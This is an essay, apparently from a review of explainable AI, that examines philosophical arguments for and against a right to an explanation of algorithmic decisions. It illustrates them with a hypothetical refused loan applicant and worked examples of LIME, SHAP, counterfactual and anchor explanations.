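Other philosophers defend similar rights on different grounds, which affect who can claim an explanation and when. In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) bases the argument solely on people's ability to plan their lives. Vaassen imagines GOV-1, a system that selects candidates for every government job. It is fair, chooses better candidates than any human panel, and lets rejected applicants ask for a non-AI system to reconsider them. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers to its questionnaire, so a student who hopes to work for the government can't tell whether to aim for higher grades, study abroad or stay in the student union. Vaassen concludes that opacity can undermine autonomy even when nothing else is wrong with a system. This argument supports telling people the criteria before they apply. It gives them little claim to be told about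 factors that matter only in rare combinations, or why they failed if the answer wouldn't help them in future.

Fleur Jongepier and Esther Keymolen appeal instead to deliberative agency, our capacity to think through the choices that are central to our lives. They argue that we have a right to an explanation when we don't understand a decision that significantly affects this capacity, whether or not a machine was involved. Unlike Vredenburgh's right, which depends on the kind of institution people are dealing with, this one depends on how the decision affects them.

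Kim and Routledge base a right to an explanation on trust. A company that collects people's data can't tell them in advance everything it will do with the data, so their consent is incomplete. They can still reasonably agree if they can trust the company to account for itself later, and on this view informed consent already includes a right to an explanation after the fact. Carnegie Mellon University's *Businesses Have a Moral Duty to Explain How Algorithms Make Decisions* (2021) presents this as a moral right. In *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, Lui, Lamb and Durodola make a related argument for a statutory right, which is that borrowers have reason to distrust both financial services and algorithms. Consent supports a claim about the data Ana gave the lender better than a claim about the refusal, since the lender never needed her permission to turn her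 down.

Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that the problem is power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. Good results aren't usually enough to make power permissible. Those who hold it must also follow proper procedures and have the authority to use it, and members of the community must be able to check that they meet both requirements. Lazar imagines a town that appoints a thousand litter constables through a secret random selection and keeps no record of it. None of the constables can prove their authority, so he thinks the town has failed to give them any.

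For Lazar, organisations owe explanations mainly to the political community, and they can often fulfil this duty by explaining a whole system. The lender could fulfil the duty by opening its system to public scrutiny without writing to Ana, and even an excellent private letter to her might not fulfil it at all.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk worries about explanations that tell people what to change to get a better result. These explanations help people reach their goals, but they also give whoever provides them power over how people live. If a child protection agency told parents that its model would rate them as safer if they moved house or gave up alcohol, the parents would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. Pamuk would prefer officials to justify the whole system publicly, by standards that citizens have settled politically. The argument counts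 against one way of supporting agency, but it does not apply to Vredenburgh's normative explanations, because those are meant to help people criticise the rules.

### Can a model have reasons?

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor (2023) agrees that explanations would be valuable but doubts that anyone can provide the ones people need. She suggests that we can at least partly explain an event by identifying difference makers, factors without which it wouldn't have happened. Suppose a bank tells a mortgage applicant that her lack of a long-term loan history made the difference. This may be all she needs to plan. But if she wants to know whether the decision was fair, she also needs to know the reason loan history counts. It might indicate that someone borrows responsibly, or it might just go together with being rich.

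Taylor sees three difficulties with a right to an explanation. It is unclear whether anyone can reliably identify the difference makers in a very complex model. It may not make sense to ask a model for its reasons, any more than it makes sense to ask a cloud why it rained. And organisations that use models would face far more scrutiny than actuaries and bank managers ever did. Taylor doesn't deny that people have a weighty interest in explanations. She questions the premise that the right would not overburden decision-makers, since it might be impossible to satisfy or require an overhaul of whole industries.

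Taylor considers whether a model might have reasons by proxy, those of the company that uses it, and replies that companies usually hide these reasons too. But companies choose to hide them, and a right to an explanation is meant to override such choices. The lender may be unable to say what "reason" its model had for giving Ana's debts so much weight, but it can still say why it chose the model, why it lets debts count and why it set the threshold where it did. These are mostly the reasons that Vredenburgh wants. Taylor's objection is much stronger against a demand to know why a complex model gave a particular applicant a particular score.

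Taylor proposes judging systems by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich or promotes racist sentencing, that is enough to object to it, however it works inside. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than on what misogynists think. Outcomes can reveal patterns that nobody could see in a single refusal. But they are less useful to an individual, since even an excellent overall record wouldn't tell Ana whether her own refusal was a mistake. Taylor says it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve each of the aims that explanations are supposed to serve.

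### Is an explanation the best remedy?

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject the right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (roughly, the idea that political power requires reasons that citizens can accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. In their view, each is superfluous, demands something nobody can provide, or serves people's aims less well than an alternative would. If explanations are superfluous or inferior to an alternative, the necessity premise fails. If they are impossible to obtain, no decision-maker could bear the burden of providing them.

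Ana's case seems to support them, because she lacks access to evidence, not an account of the model. The same is true of most of the obstructed challenges that *Beyond Explanation* classified.

Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only thing that would catch an unjustified decision, but they think these cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. That conclusion doesn't follow so easily, because Vredenburgh's weight condition requires that many people share the interest, not that it often goes unprotected. We would still think defendants had a right to a lawyer even if very few were innocent people whom only a lawyer could save, partly because nobody can identify those few in advance. Rarity matters mainly because it makes a burdensome right harder to justify, so it matters much less if explanations are easy to provide.

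A related objection is that lay people can't use explanations of complex systems. Vredenburgh's free experts are meant to deal with this, but they also change the purpose of the right. If an expert handles most of the case, perhaps the expert needs the detailed explanation rather than Ana. That seems acceptable. The objection shows only that explanations are insufficient without help, since an advocate who couldn't see the rule or the file would have no basis for contesting the decision.

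Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, raise a different problem with requiring explanations. An explanation supports self-advocacy only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it independently. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria and can't set them in advance. For example, staff at a laboratory that wants to hire a promising young researcher may recognise promise without being able to define it. If they had to give every rejected candidate reasons that an outsider could check, they might start counting publications and so hire worse researchers.

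Cordasco and Véliz find this trade-off in human decisions and a structurally similar one in AI systems. They conclude that the interest in self-advocacy can't by itself support a general right to what they call thick explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may require one in some cases. This seriously challenges the cost premise, because worse decisions also harm applicants.

This objection has less force against a right to thin explanations, such as Vredenburgh's high-level descriptions, and it applies to some decisions more than others. Hiring is often open-ended, but Vredenburgh does not settle how far her right extends in the labour market. In lending, everyone knows the aim is repayment, even if the lender has to discover what predicts it.

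### Are human minds any clearer?

Zerilli and colleagues objected in 2019 that it would be unfair to demand explanations of models' decisions if human decision-makers couldn't explain theirs either. As Peters reports, they argue that much human judgement relies on intuition and "unarticulated hunches", and that people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. If we accept such reasons from a loan officer, rejecting a simplified, after-the-fact explanation of a model looks like a double standard.

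There is some evidence that people don't know why they choose as they do. Johansson and colleagues showed participants pictures of two faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other picture and asked them to justify their choice. Most participants didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they hadn't picked.

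Even so, the double-standard objection doesn't show that there is no right to an explanation. In later work, Zerilli proposes that explanations of a model should predict its behaviour at least as accurately as human explanations predict human decisions, a standard that a model could fail. The objection undermines the demand for a complete account of what caused a decision, but neither Vredenburgh nor Vaassen makes that demand. They also treat people and machines alike, since a human panel with secret criteria would frustrate Vaassen's student as much as GOV-1 does.

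Peters challenges the comparison between people and models. He argues that when people give a reason for a decision, they also commit themselves to acting on it. A recruiter who says that she rejected someone for lack of experience can expect criticism if her later decisions contradict this, so she has an incentive to make the reason true of those decisions.

Peters finds support for this in follow-ups to the experiment with faces. When participants chose between the same pictures again, they tended to pick the face they had defended, not the one they had originally preferred. Strandberg and colleagues similarly misled people about how they had rated a political statement. Many then defended the opposite view, and the change in their views was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

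Software that explains a model has no comparable influence on the model. If it gives the person's age as the reason for a prediction of reoffending when the model relied on ethnicity, the explanation will stay false until a programmer fixes it. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent for this reason, and in 2022 he knew of no study that had directly compared how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions.

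Peters's reply helps future applicants more than it helps Ana. Suppose a loan officer gives her a reason that played no part in his decision to refuse her. If he sticks to it, his later decisions will become more predictable, but it won't be the reason he refused her. The experiments suggest that stating it could also make him surer of it. So Peters gives us grounds to value the reasons people give as an aid to planning, but not as a way to hold them to account.

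A lender could imitate this kind of commitment by forcing its model to follow the simple rule the lender gives applicants. Peters points out that this would defeat the purpose of using a complex model if complexity is what makes it accurate. The disagreement then depends on how much accuracy the lender would lose and how much a more accurate model improves its decisions.

### Accurate models and worse decisions

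Some philosophers think that sufficiently accurate models don't need to be explainable. Alex London (2019) argues that doctors already use many treatments without knowing why they work, and that insisting on explainable systems could leave more patients undiagnosed. Maya Krishnan (2020) argues that we don't need explanations to detect discrimination, because we can look for it in the distribution of outcomes. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that even people who care only about outcomes have reason to want explanations. He also reports that studies have found no clear inverse relation between accuracy and explainability, so requiring explanations may sacrifice less accuracy than it seems.

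His main argument is that an accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because a person usually makes the decision after seeing the model's output. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants tried to identify deceptive hotel reviews. Those who worked alone were right 55.5% of the time. Those who could consult a model that was right 86% of the time scored only 53.9%, because they usually stuck to their own answer when the model disagreed. Other people trust models too much. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 candidates with the help of a model. Recruiters given an 85% accurate model did worse than those given a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

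Good explanations should help with both problems, since a conclusion is easier to check if you can see the reasoning behind it, but the evidence for this is weak so far. Buijsman acknowledges that standard explanation techniques have done little or nothing to improve people's decisions. He thinks this is because they don't produce real understanding, and he notes that participants also got no better at predicting what the model would do. In a few studies, explanations designed to make the model's answers easier to check did reduce overreliance. We can conclude at most that explanations would improve outcomes if they were good enough. These studies also concern explanations for the people who use a model, so they don't show that anyone owes Ana an explanation.

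Buijsman's argument about correcting mistakes is more relevant to her. Decisions should improve over time if the people they affect can challenge the bad ones. People can challenge the data by looking at their files, but to challenge the reasoning, they need to know what it was. Explanations may therefore be one way to get the better outcomes that Taylor and London want. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system led to better results anyway, this argument would give us no reason to reject it. We would then have to decide whether autonomy and accountability matter enough to accept worse results, and he thinks both are important in their own right.

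He suggests that organisations can often avoid this choice by explaining the decision instead of the model. One system for detecting sepsis, for example, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests but leaves the diagnosis to doctors, who can use the test results to explain it. Buijsman also describes a health insurer that lets a model approve straightforward claims and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without the model. Anyone whose claim is rejected can ask the employee who rejected it why.

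Ana's lender could do the same, letting the model approve loans but leaving every refusal to a loan officer who hasn't seen the score. This would cost more, and an officer who knew how the system worked could still guess that Ana's score was low. The officer's reasons might also be partly invented, as Zerilli and colleagues would point out. But Ana could ask which debts the officer had counted, and the officer could check the file and tell her.

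## What do explanation methods reveal about a single decision?

A loan officer who refused Ana could tell her which debts he had counted. If a model refused her and no officer looked at her application, the lender has to work out afterwards why her score was low. Explanation methods are techniques for doing this. Four of the best known are LIME, Shapley values, counterfactual explanations and anchors. All of them can treat the model as a sealed box: the lender changes some of the inputs, runs the model again and records what happens to the output. They therefore work on models that nobody can read. But they only show how the output responds to the inputs, and Ana learns nothing from them about why the lender wanted it to respond that way. (Language models, which can also state reasons in words, raise problems of their own.)

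An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computed. Nobody can check this by hand for a model with hundreds of decision trees, so it helps to start with a model small enough to check.

### Ana's score on one line

Suppose the lender uses logistic regression with only three features:

log-odds of repayment = −0.5 + 0.05 × income − 0.04 × debt ratio + 0.10 × years at address

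Income is in thousands of euros a year, and the debt ratio is what the applicant owes as a percentage of that income. Log-odds are another way of writing a probability, and they are convenient here because the features' contributions add up. If *L* is the log-odds, the probability is *p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴸ), so log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 0.5. The lender approves applicants whose probability of repaying is above 0.60, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.405.

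According to the lender's file, Ana earns €36,000, has a debt ratio of 35% and has lived at her address for 2 years, rounded up. Her log-odds are −0.5 + 1.8 − 1.4 + 0.2 = 0.1, which gives a probability of repaying of 0.525. The lender refuses her because her log-odds are about 0.305 below its cutoff.

### Fitting a simple model around one person

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Their idea is that a model can be very complicated overall and still behave simply for people who closely resemble Ana. LIME works as follows:

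1. Generate a large number of variants of the person's record, often several thousand.
2. Run the original model on each variant.
3. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the real record.
4. Fit a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features, so that mistakes on close variants count most.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

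Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where *f* is the original model, *z* stands for each variant in turn, π(z) is the variant's weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where *D* is the variant's distance from the real record and σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.

The original version switches parts of the input, such as words in a text, on and off. If we vary Ana's three numbers slightly instead, the fitted slopes are about 1.2 percentage points of probability for each extra thousand euros, −1.0 for each extra point of debt ratio and 2.5 for each extra year at her address. The slopes are faithful because they are the model's own weights converted into probabilities near Ana's score. They are also easy to misread, since time at her address has the steepest slope but there is no reason to compare one year with one thousand euros.

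The settings matter more when the model is more complex. Suppose the model lowers applicants' scores sharply once their debt ratio passes 34%. With a small σ, LIME mostly compares Ana with people just on either side of that threshold, and her debts look decisive. With a large σ, LIME approximates the sharp drop as a gentle slope, and her debts look less important. Somebody has to choose σ, the distance measure, the number of variants and how many features to report, and nothing in Ana's application determines the right choices. The variants are also a random sample, so a second run can give a different answer. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling among several sources of uncertainty in LIME.

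Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a faithful explanation of this kind may not exist if the opaque model is highly irregular even close to the person. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and reporting the result. If the lender sent Ana her slopes without that figure, she could not tell how much to trust them.

LIME can be very useful to people who build models. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished texts about atheism from texts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on examples not used in training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer who sees this knows that the accuracy figure is misleading and can clean the data. Ana has neither the data nor the means to rerun the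 model, so the same output is much less useful to her.

### Dividing up the score

A feature attribution divides a model's output into shares credited to each feature. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which calculates these shares using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

The calculation needs a starting point, so we use the average applicant. Suppose this applicant earns €40,000, has a debt ratio of 25% and has lived at one address for 6 years. The model gives them log-odds of 1.1, which is 1.0 higher than Ana's. To divide up this difference, we can turn the average applicant into Ana one feature at a time. Lowering the income takes the log-odds from 1.1 to 0.9, raising the debt ratio takes them to 0.5, and shortening the time at the address takes them to 0.1. Income therefore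 contributes −0.2, and debts and address contribute −0.4 each.

The order of the changes makes no difference here, because each feature contributes the same amount whatever the others are. Each share is the feature's weight times Ana's difference from the average, a shortcut that Lundberg and Lee give for linear models with independent features. But if the model took off another 0.3 for applicants with both high debts and a recent move, whichever of those two changes came second would be assigned the whole penalty. Shapley values solve this by averaging over every possible order, so debts and address would each get half of the penalty and end up with −0.55.

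With *n* features, the share of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, and f(S) is the output when only the features in *S* have Ana's values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The number of combinations rises from eight with three features to over a billion with thirty, so in practice software estimates the shares by sampling or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

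Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only shares of this additive kind with three desirable properties. The shares add up to the model's output. A feature missing from the input gets nothing. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share doesn't fall. The theorem applies only once somebody has decided what it means for a feature to be missing, which in Ana's case means deciding whom to compare her with, so it doesn't prove that her refusal has one correct attribution.

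One option is the average applicant. Another is a typical approved applicant, who might earn €50,000, have a debt ratio of 20% and have lived at one address for 6 years.

| Feature | Ana | Average applicant | Ana's share | Typical approved applicant | Ana's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand euros) | 36 | 40 | −0.2 | 50 | −0.7 |
| Debt ratio (%) | 35 | 25 | −0.4 | 20 | −0.6 |
| Years at address | 2 | 6 | −0.4 | 6 | −0.4 |
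| Log-odds | 0.1 | 1.1 | −1.0 in total | 1.8 | −1.7 in total |

Compared with the average applicant, Ana's debts and recent move are equally large problems, and her income matters least. Compared with people who get loans, her income is the biggest problem. Both attributions are correct, but they use different comparisons. If the law requires the lender to give the main reason, or a customer asks for it, the lender can change the answer by changing the comparison.

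Correlated features require another choice. When only Ana's income is known, SHAP in principle uses the model's average prediction for people with that income. If people who earn €36,000 have an average debt ratio of 28%, then learning Ana's income lowers the expected log-odds from 1.1 to 0.78 instead of 0.9, and SHAP attributes more of the result to her income and less to her debts. Lundberg and Lee also describe simpler calculations that treat the features as independent, which would leave the original attributions unchanged. Ana would need to know which version the lender used.

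### The nearest approval

A counterfactual explanation describes changes to the input that would have changed the decision. The lender would have approved Ana's loan if she had earned €6,200 more, if her debt ratio had been 7.7 points lower, or if she had lived at her address for 3.1 more years. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) recommends such explanations partly because people can use them without understanding the model's internal logic.

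Their method searches for an altered record x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the output the applicant wants, and *d* is the distance between the altered record and the real one. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to y′, while the second term keeps the changes small.

Which changes count as small depends on *d*. If we simply compare the numbers, 3.1 more years is the smallest change, so it would be the lender's explanation. If the lender recorded time at an address in months, the same change would be about 37, and the smallest number would be the €6,200 of income. To avoid this, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of people's values from the median:

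d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The result then depends on how much each feature varies among the people in the data, not on the units. If these deviations are 10 for income, 8 for the debt ratio and 4 for years at an address, Ana's three changes have sizes of 0.62, 0.96 and 0.78, so the income change is the smallest. If debt ratios vary more, with a deviation of 14, the debt change shrinks to 0.55 and becomes the smallest. Some distance measures square the differences, which favours many small changes over one large one. With squaring and the original units, Ana would need roughly €1,100 more income, a debt ratio 0.9 points lower and 2.2 more years at her address, all at once.

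Wachter and colleagues show that a poor choice of distance can produce unrealistic explanations. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. One black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With unscaled squared distances, the nearest hypothetical student with an average prediction was white, with an exam score of 28.9 and a grade average of 5.3, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. With rescaled distances, the nearest was also white, with a grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4.

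The counterfactuals that changed black students' race are evidence that the network's predictions for those students depended on race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged isn't evidence that race was irrelevant. The same biased network produced counterfactuals for white students that didn't involve race. So if Ana suspects that her ethnic origin counted against her, a letter about €6,200 of income doesn't rule that out.

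### A rule that guarantees a refusal

Two years after LIME, its inventors identified a weakness in it, which is that people can't tell how far an explanation extends beyond the case in front of them. Someone who learns that "not" made a review containing "not bad" more positive may expect the word to have the same effect in "not good". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed explaining predictions with rules instead. An anchor is a set of conditions that is almost always sufficient for the outcome, whatever else is true of the person. Formally, a rule *A* that holds for the person *x* is an anchor if

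P( f(z) = f(x) given that A holds for z ) ≥ q

where *z* is a random variant and *q* is the required precision, which they set at 0.95. The algorithm starts with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time and estimates the precision by running the model on samples. Among the rules that are precise enough, it favours those with more coverage, meaning that they apply to more cases.

One anchor for Ana is "income of at most €36,000, debt ratio of at least 35%, and 5 years or less at the address". The strongest applicant who could meet these conditions has log-odds of 0.4, just below the 0.405 required, so the model refuses everyone who meets them. But "income of at most €40,000, debt ratio of at least 35%, and 3 years or less at the address" is also an anchor, for the same reason. Ana might conclude that her address is the obstacle if she sees one rule, and her income if she sees the other.

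Anchors tend to be shorter for people far from the threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model of 400 decision trees on loans from the Lending Club website. A credit score of 649 or less was enough alone for the model to predict a bad loan. One anchor for predicting a good loan included both a score between 649 and 699 and a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000.

In their user study, people predicted the model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort using anchors than using linear explanations such as LIME's. However, the Alan Turing Institute notes that the method must divide continuous features into bands, which can create arbitrary thresholds, and that it sometimes finds no suitable rule. An anchor describes what is enough to keep Ana out, which may be of little help if she wants to know what would get her in.

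### Who chooses among true explanations?

The model that refused Ana is about as simple as a credit model can be, yet the lender could truthfully blame her income, her debts or her address. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue in *Explanation Hacking* (2024) that this choice creates an ethical problem for explanations designed to offer recourse, because somebody has to select from the many available counterfactuals and may do so to serve other interests. They think explanations should aim at understanding instead. For Ana, that would presumably include knowing that she was close to the threshold and that a change in any of the three features could have got her over it.

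The lender has an interest in which explanation it gives. If it would rather not discuss why moving house counts against people, it can tell an applicant about her income instead. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, add that decision-makers can also manipulate explanation methods to produce misleading results.

Different explanation methods often give conflicting results for the same model. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom said they encountered it in their everyday work, and called for better ways to tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou point out that even a single method can produce several explanations.

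Some of this disagreement is error that better computation can reduce, for example when LIME's simple model fits badly or a sample is too small. But Ana's case shows that the methods would disagree even if they all worked perfectly. Her address has the steepest slope, it ties with her debts when she is compared with the average applicant, and her income comes first when she is compared with approved applicants. More computing power won't settle which of these is the real reason, because the methods measure different things.

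*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This might spare developers some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. A lender that retrained its model this way would also change who gets a loan.

Attributions also have a mathematical limit. Fokkema and colleagues (2023) proved that no attribution method can in general both guide people towards a better decision and be robust, meaning that small differences between people never cause large differences in their explanations. Suppose a lender offers small loans of up to €5,000 and car loans of €10,000 or more, and refuses everything in between. Applicants can change the amount they ask for by up to €3,000. The attribution should point down for someone who asked for €6,000, because they need to ask for less, and up for someone who asked for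 €9,000, because they need to ask for more. If the attribution changes smoothly between these amounts, it must be zero somewhere, and an applicant at that point gets no guidance even though they could have got a loan by changing the amount. If it jumps, two nearly identical applicants get opposite advice.

Ana's model has no such gap, since more income always helps and more debt always hurts. The theorem shows that failures must exist for some models and some people, but not that they are common. An obvious workaround is to give people several options instead of one attribution.

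More recently, some researchers have studied what people can do with explanations, whichever method produced them. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors can show at most that a model makes mistakes on cases similar to a person's, which isn't enough to overturn the decision about that person. Other researchers have tested whether explanations at least help people do better next time.

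### From an explanation to advice

Ana's counterfactuals show which inputs would have led to a different decision, but not which actions would bring those inputs about, a distinction Karimi and colleagues stress in *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020). A counterfactual changes some inputs and holds the others fixed. When a person acts, other inputs change as well, so good advice requires a causal model of how the inputs affect one another.

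The credit model alone can't show how a change in Ana's income would affect her other inputs. The figure of €6,200 in extra income assumes that her debt ratio stays at 35%. According to the file, she owes €12,600, and if she earns more while owing the same amount, the ratio falls. A raise of €3,600 would then be enough. But if she can only get the raise by taking a job in another city, she will have to move, and her years at the address will go back to zero. Her log-odds will then be about 0.21, and the lender will refuse her again.

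Following advice can also get an applicant approved without making them more likely to repay. Freiesleben and colleagues describe recourse as a way to change both the decision and the actual outcome that the decision-maker wants to predict, so that Ana gets the loan and repays it. Paying off debts plausibly does both. Staying in the same flat for three more years probably wouldn't make her more likely to repay, even if people who rarely move repay more often on average.

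Advice of that sort may stop working if many applicants follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, point out that people who act on such recommendations change the data. When the lender refits its model to the new data, the threshold may move. Ana could stay in her flat for three years and find that the time counts for less than it used to.

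Huang and Grote describe two philosophical accounts of why recourse is still valuable. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano think it matters because people plan their lives over time and need to be able to achieve their goals other than by accident. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien appeal to the capability approach, which judges how well people's lives are going partly by what they have a real opportunity to do. On that view, a recommendation is valuable only if people can act on it, and recommendations must be varied enough to suit people's different preferences and constraints. A single counterfactual chosen without considering Ana's circumstances may not meet this standard.

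Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, tested how useful counterfactuals are. Researchers had proposed more than 350 algorithms for generating them, but according to Upadhyay and colleagues, no user study had tested whether they were the best kind of explanation for recourse. Participants played career counsellors whose students had been rejected for an internship. They had to choose courses that would get each student accepted as soon as possible, using either a counterfactual or a ranked list of the three skills that mattered most. The model that decided the applications had no information about when the courses ran.

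In the main experiment, which analyzed 100 participants, success rates were almost the same with counterfactuals (78.5%) and lists (77.2%), but speed differed. When the timetable suited the counterfactual's recommendation, students took 2.00 semesters with counterfactuals and 2.08 with lists. When it didn't, they took 2.90 with counterfactuals and 2.47 with lists, on a range of only 2 to 3. Most participants followed the counterfactual closely even when a faster route existed.

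In a follow-up, attributions that also showed how much each skill mattered did no better than plain lists. In another follow-up, two counterfactuals led to more acceptances than a list did, but those acceptances still took longer when the timetable was awkward. Participants liked the lists least in all three experiments, so people's preferences may be a poor guide to what helps them.

The online participants made plans for fictional students, and the experimenters designed the awkward timetables to make the recommended courses slow, so the results don't show how often real applicants would be better off with a list. But real applicants often have circumstances that a lender's model doesn't record. Ana may be unable to work more hours because she is caring for a parent, or she may be able to pay off a debt by selling something. She can take these into account more easily if she knows what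 matters to the lender than if she has only one target. The findings support giving people several options along with the main factors, at least where the lender doesn't disclose the whole formula.

### Should the lender use a model people can read?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that organisations should make high-stakes decisions with interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow, rather than explain opaque models after the fact. As Wasserman Rozen and colleagues report, she objects that these explanations are usually second models meant to imitate the first. If the imitation were perfect, the organisation could use it instead of the original. Otherwise, the explanation must be wrong in some cases.

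With an interpretable model, the lender could give Ana the formula, perhaps as a table of points like SCHUFA's new score. She or an adviser could then work out all her counterfactuals, including those the lender might have preferred not to mention, and nobody would have to wonder whether the explanation was faithful. But the formula wouldn't identify the main reason for a refusal, since the conflicting attributions in Ana's case all came from a model that anyone can follow with a calculator. It also wouldn't show whether her debt ratio really is 35%, or whether a recent move should count against anyone.

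Simple kinds of model can also be hard to read. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, nobody can be expected to understand it from the weights alone. A readable model may still be unfair. Wachter and colleagues cite a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which relying mainly on features that people considered fair reduced accuracy and slightly increased racial bias.

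Lenders like Ana's would often lose little accuracy by following Rudin's proposal, as Cofone and Strandburg suggest, and Buijsman too. The usual objection is that simple models make more mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in 2018 that almost no interpretable rule-based system was suitable for text or images, and that such systems were not accurate enough in some other areas. The point about text and images hardly affects Ana's lender, because a credit file is a table of recorded facts. The lender should at least build a good interpretable model and compare it with the opaque one. If the opaque model is much better at predicting who will repay, applicants also have something to gain from it, and the lender can tell them how much.

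### What the law expects reasons to do

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still fail to do what reasons are meant to do in law. In *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), Wasserman Rozen and colleagues identify four functions of legal reason-giving: making decisions better and fairer, supporting due process by helping people challenge decisions, acknowledging the agency of the people involved, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. They conclude that explanations of AI systems for the people affected serve only the last of these.

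The argument about better decisions is that having to give reasons puts pressure on people. An officer who must write down why she refused Ana may read the file more carefully and drop a reason she would be embarrassed to state. In support, Wasserman Rozen and colleagues point to an exception. Juries don't have to give reasons, but the law restrains their judgement by other means, such as deliberation. Explaining a model's score puts no such pressure on the model, as Peters also pointed out.

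This is right about a finished model, but people choose and revise models. A lender that has to tell thousands of applicants that they lost points for moving house may decide to drop the feature. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that explanations might influence developers and others around a model, but say this needs further evidence.

On due process, they argue that explanation methods produce clues, which experts have to investigate before anyone knows the real cause of a decision. Ordinary people often can't interpret the results. Ana would struggle to use the information that her debts contributed −0.4 to her log-odds. A clue can still help if it leads her to a record she can check, as "your debt ratio is 35%" might. But showing her the file would be simpler, as Huang and Grote concluded.

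They also doubt that a machine-generated explanation can acknowledge anyone's agency, since a machine doesn't acknowledge anything. This is less of an obstacle than it seems if the duties of respect fall on the people who use a system, as Laitinen and Sahlgren argue. The lender can show respect for Ana by checking the explanation, standing by it and answering her questions about it, but not merely by having software insert it into her letter.

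Wasserman Rozen and colleagues worry most about the function that explanation methods do serve, which is strengthening authority. The pressure to justify their decisions can make human officials more trustworthy as well as more trusted, but automatically generated explanations may increase trust without that pressure. A 2017 review by Nunes and Jannach, which Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite, suggests that some researchers have pursued this effect deliberately. Research on using explanations to show how systems operate had levelled off or declined, while research on using them to increase trust, persuasion and satisfaction had grown sharply. That finding is almost a decade old, but lenders still have an interest in explanations that satisfy customers. Ana might well find a letter that neatly lists factors more convincing than one that merely mentions "insufficient credit standing", even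 if one of those factors is a debt she no longer has.

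## Can a language model's stated reasons or internal workings explain its decisions?

Ana's lender uses a scoring model, which outputs only a number. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also write out reasons. It generates text piece by piece, with each piece depending on everything before it. Organisations now use language models to screen job applicants, summarise files and draft decisions. If a lender asked one why Ana should not get a loan, it would write several fluent paragraphs about her debts and her recent move. Ana would find these much easier to read than a feature attribution or a counterfactual, but they might have little to do with why the model recommended refusing her.

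A lender could instead keep its scoring formula and use the language model only to write letters. One reason is that the model might be poor at scoring borrowers. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), three small language models gave a borrower who repaid a better score than one who didn't only 59% to 67% of the time, while guessing would achieve 50%. Larger models may do better. Keeping the formula would also let the lender compare each letter with it, which is impossible if the language model makes the decision.

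### How reasons and answers come apart

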